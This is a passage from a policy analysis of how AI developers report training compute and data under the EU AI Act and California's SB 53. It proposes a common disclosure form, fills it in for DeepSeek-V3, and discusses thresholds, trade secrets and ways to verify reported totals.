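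SB 53, by contrast, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing one, a Californian developer must publish the languages the model supports, its types of output and its intended uses. The list of languages doesn't show how much of the training data was in each language. The law also doesn't require a compute figure, so outsiders have to take the developer's word on whether a model is above the threshold.

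### What developers publish without being made to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores leading AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, but they don't suggest that voluntary disclosure is filling the gaps in the law.

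IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could do the same, because their largest models compete more directly with one another and their training methods would be more useful to rivals.

### Proposals for the Commission

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute by both the chip formula and the operation count. They would also ask for supporting evidence: the number and type of chips in each phase, the number format, the expected utilisation, the training time, the architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. They consider two sections of Meta's Llama 3 report a good example of such documentation, although it lacks complete information about the training data.

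Their model guidance combines the two estimates into a harmonic mean:

**Combined estimate = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)**

where A is the result from the chips and B the result from the operation count. The harmonic mean leans towards the lower of the two and can never reach twice its value. For Model H, with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by chip hours and 6.6 × 10²² by the 6PD rule, it gives 1.2 × 10²³. That is above the threshold for general-purpose models, but neither original estimate is within 30% of it. If either one is right, the combined figure fails the Commission's accuracy test.

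Averaging works better when the two estimates are close. By the formula, both lie within 30% of the combined figure if the higher is no more than 1.6 times the lower. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of a factor of 1.4 among 23 models, which meets that condition. When the gap exceeds a factor of 1.6, a regulator would learn more from an explanation of it than from an average.

The study is less consistent about which method should come first. Its comparison of the two favours the chip formula for regulation, because that formula is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But chip records can't easily show which work counts towards the total, and current tools can't measure each program's utilisation when several share a chip. The Commission exempts recomputation and the training of reward models, so a developer using only the chip formula would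 have to run exempt work on separate hardware or subtract an estimate of it. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against rules that exclude particular techniques, although their own definition of cumulative compute excludes several.

They also propose that developers give notice in three stages, first when they commit chips to the run, then after training, and again when the model is final. Different passages of the study place the first notice between a few days and four weeks before training starts. The later notices would correct the forecast if utilisation differed from the plan or the developer added unscheduled reinforcement learning.

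### Whether to raise the threshold to 10²⁶

Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator can examine each one properly. Epoch AI had already identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would pass that level by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

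In Epoch AI's middle forecast, about 10 models pass 10²⁶ by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have met the study's target for most of 2026 and then begun to capture too many models. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have to double, or slightly more than double, at each half-yearly review to keep pace with the largest models.

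The case for raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP depends on large training runs remaining a good guide to which models are most advanced. That has become doubtful, because some Claude models have advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If the threshold were raised, the Commission might have to designate such models individually, which the AI Act allows but which requires a decision on each one. The study acknowledges that rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but it gives priority to the regulator's limited staff, which is a reason to raise it.

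Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If that estimate were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. An automatic rule would therefore need reliable reports from the companies with the largest training runs, and it would give them a reason to disclose or withhold figures strategically. Erben and colleagues raise this concern too, and they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body instead of fixed reviews.

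### A common form, filled in for DeepSeek-V3

A more useful form would combine the study's technical fields with the data fields that the EU documents lack. The table shows such a form, filled in with what DeepSeek published about DeepSeek-V3, and marks who needs each field. "Regulator" means an authority that must decide whether a model passes a compute threshold, and "forecaster" includes researchers who study scaling.

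| Field | Entry for DeepSeek-V3 | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for pretraining | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from DeepSeek's operations per token | Both |
| Compute for training on longer passages | 119,000 chip hours; about 10²³ FLOP by outside calculation | Both |
| Compute for post-training | 5,000 chip hours; no operation count | Both |
| Compute for generating training data | Blank | Both |
| Compute that the law exempts, listed by type | Blank at release; DeepSeek later published chip hours for R1 | Both |
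| Chips | 2,048 H800s, 2.788 million hours | Regulator |
| Utilisation and how it was worked out | 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, counting causal attention | Regulator |
| Active and total parameters | 37 billion and 671 billion | Both |
| Passage lengths | 4,096 tokens, then 32,000 and 128,000 | Regulator |
| Number format | Mostly 8-bit, with 16-bit and 32-bit parts | Regulator |
| Tokens seen | 14.8 trillion in pretraining | Both |
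| Unique tokens, with the deduplication rule | Blank | Forecaster |
| Bytes of text | Blank | Forecaster |
| Tokenizer | Public, with about 128,000 entries | Forecaster |
| Language shares by bytes | Blank | Forecaster |
| Share of synthetic text | Blank | Both |
| Error range | Blank | Both |

Seven of the seventeen fields were still blank when DeepSeek-V3 was released, even though it is one of the best-documented large models. The technical fields were nearly complete, but most of the data fields were empty.

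For the EU threshold, the blanks hardly matter. Pretraining with the extra prediction module, training on longer passages and post-training come to about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵, DeepSeek would have had to spend another 6 × 10²⁴ on generating data. With a model of DeepSeek-V3's own size, at 2P operations per token, that is

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 37 billion) = 81 trillion tokens,

more than five times the pretraining text. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use as much compute after about 7.4 trillion tokens, still far more than the fine-tuning examples that DeepSeek describes. A regulator can be confident that the model is below the threshold without the missing entries.

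The missing details matter more to a forecaster. At 3 bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens would be 44 terabytes of text, and at 4.5 bytes they would be 67 terabytes. The tokenizer is public, so anyone could narrow this range if DeepSeek published the share of text in each language. The missing count of unique tokens adds more uncertainty to forecasts of when developers will run out of text. DeepSeek would have used 14.8 trillion distinct tokens if it trained on everything once, but only 3.7 trillion if it made four passes. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the model would have learned almost as much from four passes, so its performance would not reveal how many DeepSeek made.

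Some fields on the form would be useful only if their instructions were exact. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers using several number formats apply the chip's peak speed for the smallest format, as a cautious assumption. For DeepSeek-V3, this would be the 8-bit peak, but the published utilisation of 38.9% is a share of the 16-bit peak. Combining the two gives 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct total. The form would have to require peak speed and utilisation for the same number format. It would also need separate token counts for each passage length, so that readers could add the computation for attention.

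### Trade secrets

If a company published its compute total and active parameter count, readers could use the 6PD rule to estimate its token count. Erben and colleagues consider architecture and dataset size more sensitive than utilisation, which is one reason they favour the chip formula.

The form could have two versions, a full one for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. The public version could give compute in bands whose upper limit is about 3.2 times the lower, such as 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who took the middle of a band on a logarithmic scale would be wrong by a factor of 1.8 at most. That is more precise than Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, which allow for an error of up to a factor of 3, and far more precise than its estimates for most closed models.

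For DeepSeek-V3, the band would be 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival who knew the active parameter count could work out only that the model was trained on between 14 and 45 trillion tokens. Bands would work less well for the one-third rule, since a company whose modification was near the limit would need the exact figure. The developer could give the company that figure privately, or the AI Office could tell it whether the planned modification was over the limit.

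Language shares and unique tokens are harder to protect in this way, because a developer's choice and mixture of data may be its most valued secret. Apertus's developers published theirs, but they are public institutions. Broad shares, such as the percentage of bytes in English, other languages and code, would reveal less than a list of sources and would still have prevented the confusion between Llama's 8% and Apertus's 40%.

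### The cost to small developers

A large company can fill in most of the form by copying existing records. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because it is so expensive. A small developer also has the main technical entries at hand. The configuration file lists the model's dimensions, and the training program records tokens and chip hours. The developer can find the number of bytes by adding up the sizes of the text files before it deletes them.

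Counting unique tokens is the exception, because finding near-duplicates across trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation. A form could require only the count from whatever deduplication the developer had already done, along with the rule used to identify duplicates.

The length of the form could also depend on how close the model is to a threshold. With the Commission's 30% margin, a developer whose best estimate is below 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP can rule out a true value above 10²⁵. That developer could submit just a total, a method, the active parameters and the tokens seen. For the lower threshold, the equivalent limit is 7.7 × 10²², just above the Commission's estimate of 7.5 × 10²² for Model A. A short form would be enough for that model if the estimate were right, but its apparent chip hours suggest twice as much compute. Developers this close to the limit would also have to report the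 result of the second method.

A common form would save some small companies work. Anyone who modifies a model now has to find or estimate its training compute, and several companies modifying the same model may each do this separately and reach different answers. One published figure would replace those estimates.

### Work moved out of the count

Erben and colleagues share Casper and colleagues' worry about evasion, warning that each legal definition encourages designs that comply technically but avoid the law's purpose. The form deals with this by listing exempt compute next to the total, much as Casper and colleagues' itemised accounts would. In the hypothetical project, the developer would report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as its legal total and 12.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as exempt compute for teacher training, discarded branches and recomputation. The regulator would notice if the exempt figure grew from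 one model to the next while the legal total stayed just under the threshold.

Listing the exempt work would give the Commission evidence for changing an exemption or designating the model individually. It would also help forecasters, who currently can't tell whether a model that reached a high score with little compute had a better training method or a large teacher model. It would not change how the law treats the exempt work, so a developer could still use the exemptions to stay below the threshold.

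Work done by another company is harder to include. A developer that buys synthetic data may not know which model produced it or how many samples the seller rejected. Erben and colleagues object to treating purchased data differently from data generated in-house, since both give the developer the same kind of text. The form could record the number of purchased synthetic tokens and the model that generated them, if known. This would reveal large purchases without requiring developers to invent a FLOP figure for work that nobody measured.

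### Checking a reported total

The developer would supply everything on the form. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute. Honest developers can also make mistakes, as the tenfold gap for Model H shows.

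Comparing the results of the two counting methods is the easiest check, but it can miss inaccurate reports and flag accurate ones. The form would have to require measured utilisation, because utilisation derived from the operation count makes the two results agree automatically. Honest estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a reported spread of 0.68 around that figure, so a regulator that investigated every difference above 30% would investigate many accurate reports. The limit of 1.6 derived from the harmonic mean would be a more practical trigger, though it would still flag some accurate reports.

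Counters inside the chips offer a more independent measurement. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, their readings came within about a percentage point of the corrected software figure for one model and revealed that the figure for another was twice what it should have been. Multiplying the measured activity by the peak speed and the running time would give a total that does not depend on anyone's formula for the architecture. However, the total would include recomputation, which the Commission exempts, and a developer would still control which records it handed over. Those records could also be very large. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

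The size of a cluster limits how much computation a developer could have done in a given time, and the developer can't easily dispute that limit. At 40% utilisation, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could perform about 7 × 10²² operations a day in 16-bit arithmetic and would need 143 days to reach 10²⁵. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which xAI had running by July 2024, could reach 10²⁵ in three days and 10²⁶ in 29. Knowing who owns such clusters therefore narrows the search for unreported runs to a few companies, but it doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, serving users or running experiments.

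Cloud companies could supply some of the missing evidence because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that the law could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules, but find it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission the authority to impose this. Cloud companies would have no such records for a developer that owns its data centres.

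Benchmark scores can show that a model performs unusually well for its reported compute. But Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from scores is far too imprecise to confirm a total to within 30%, and an efficient model, such as a sparse or distilled one, could make an accurate report look false. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who could reveal a training run that left no public trace. Even with all these methods, they expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new legal powers or international agreements, because developers can train a model in any country with enough chips.
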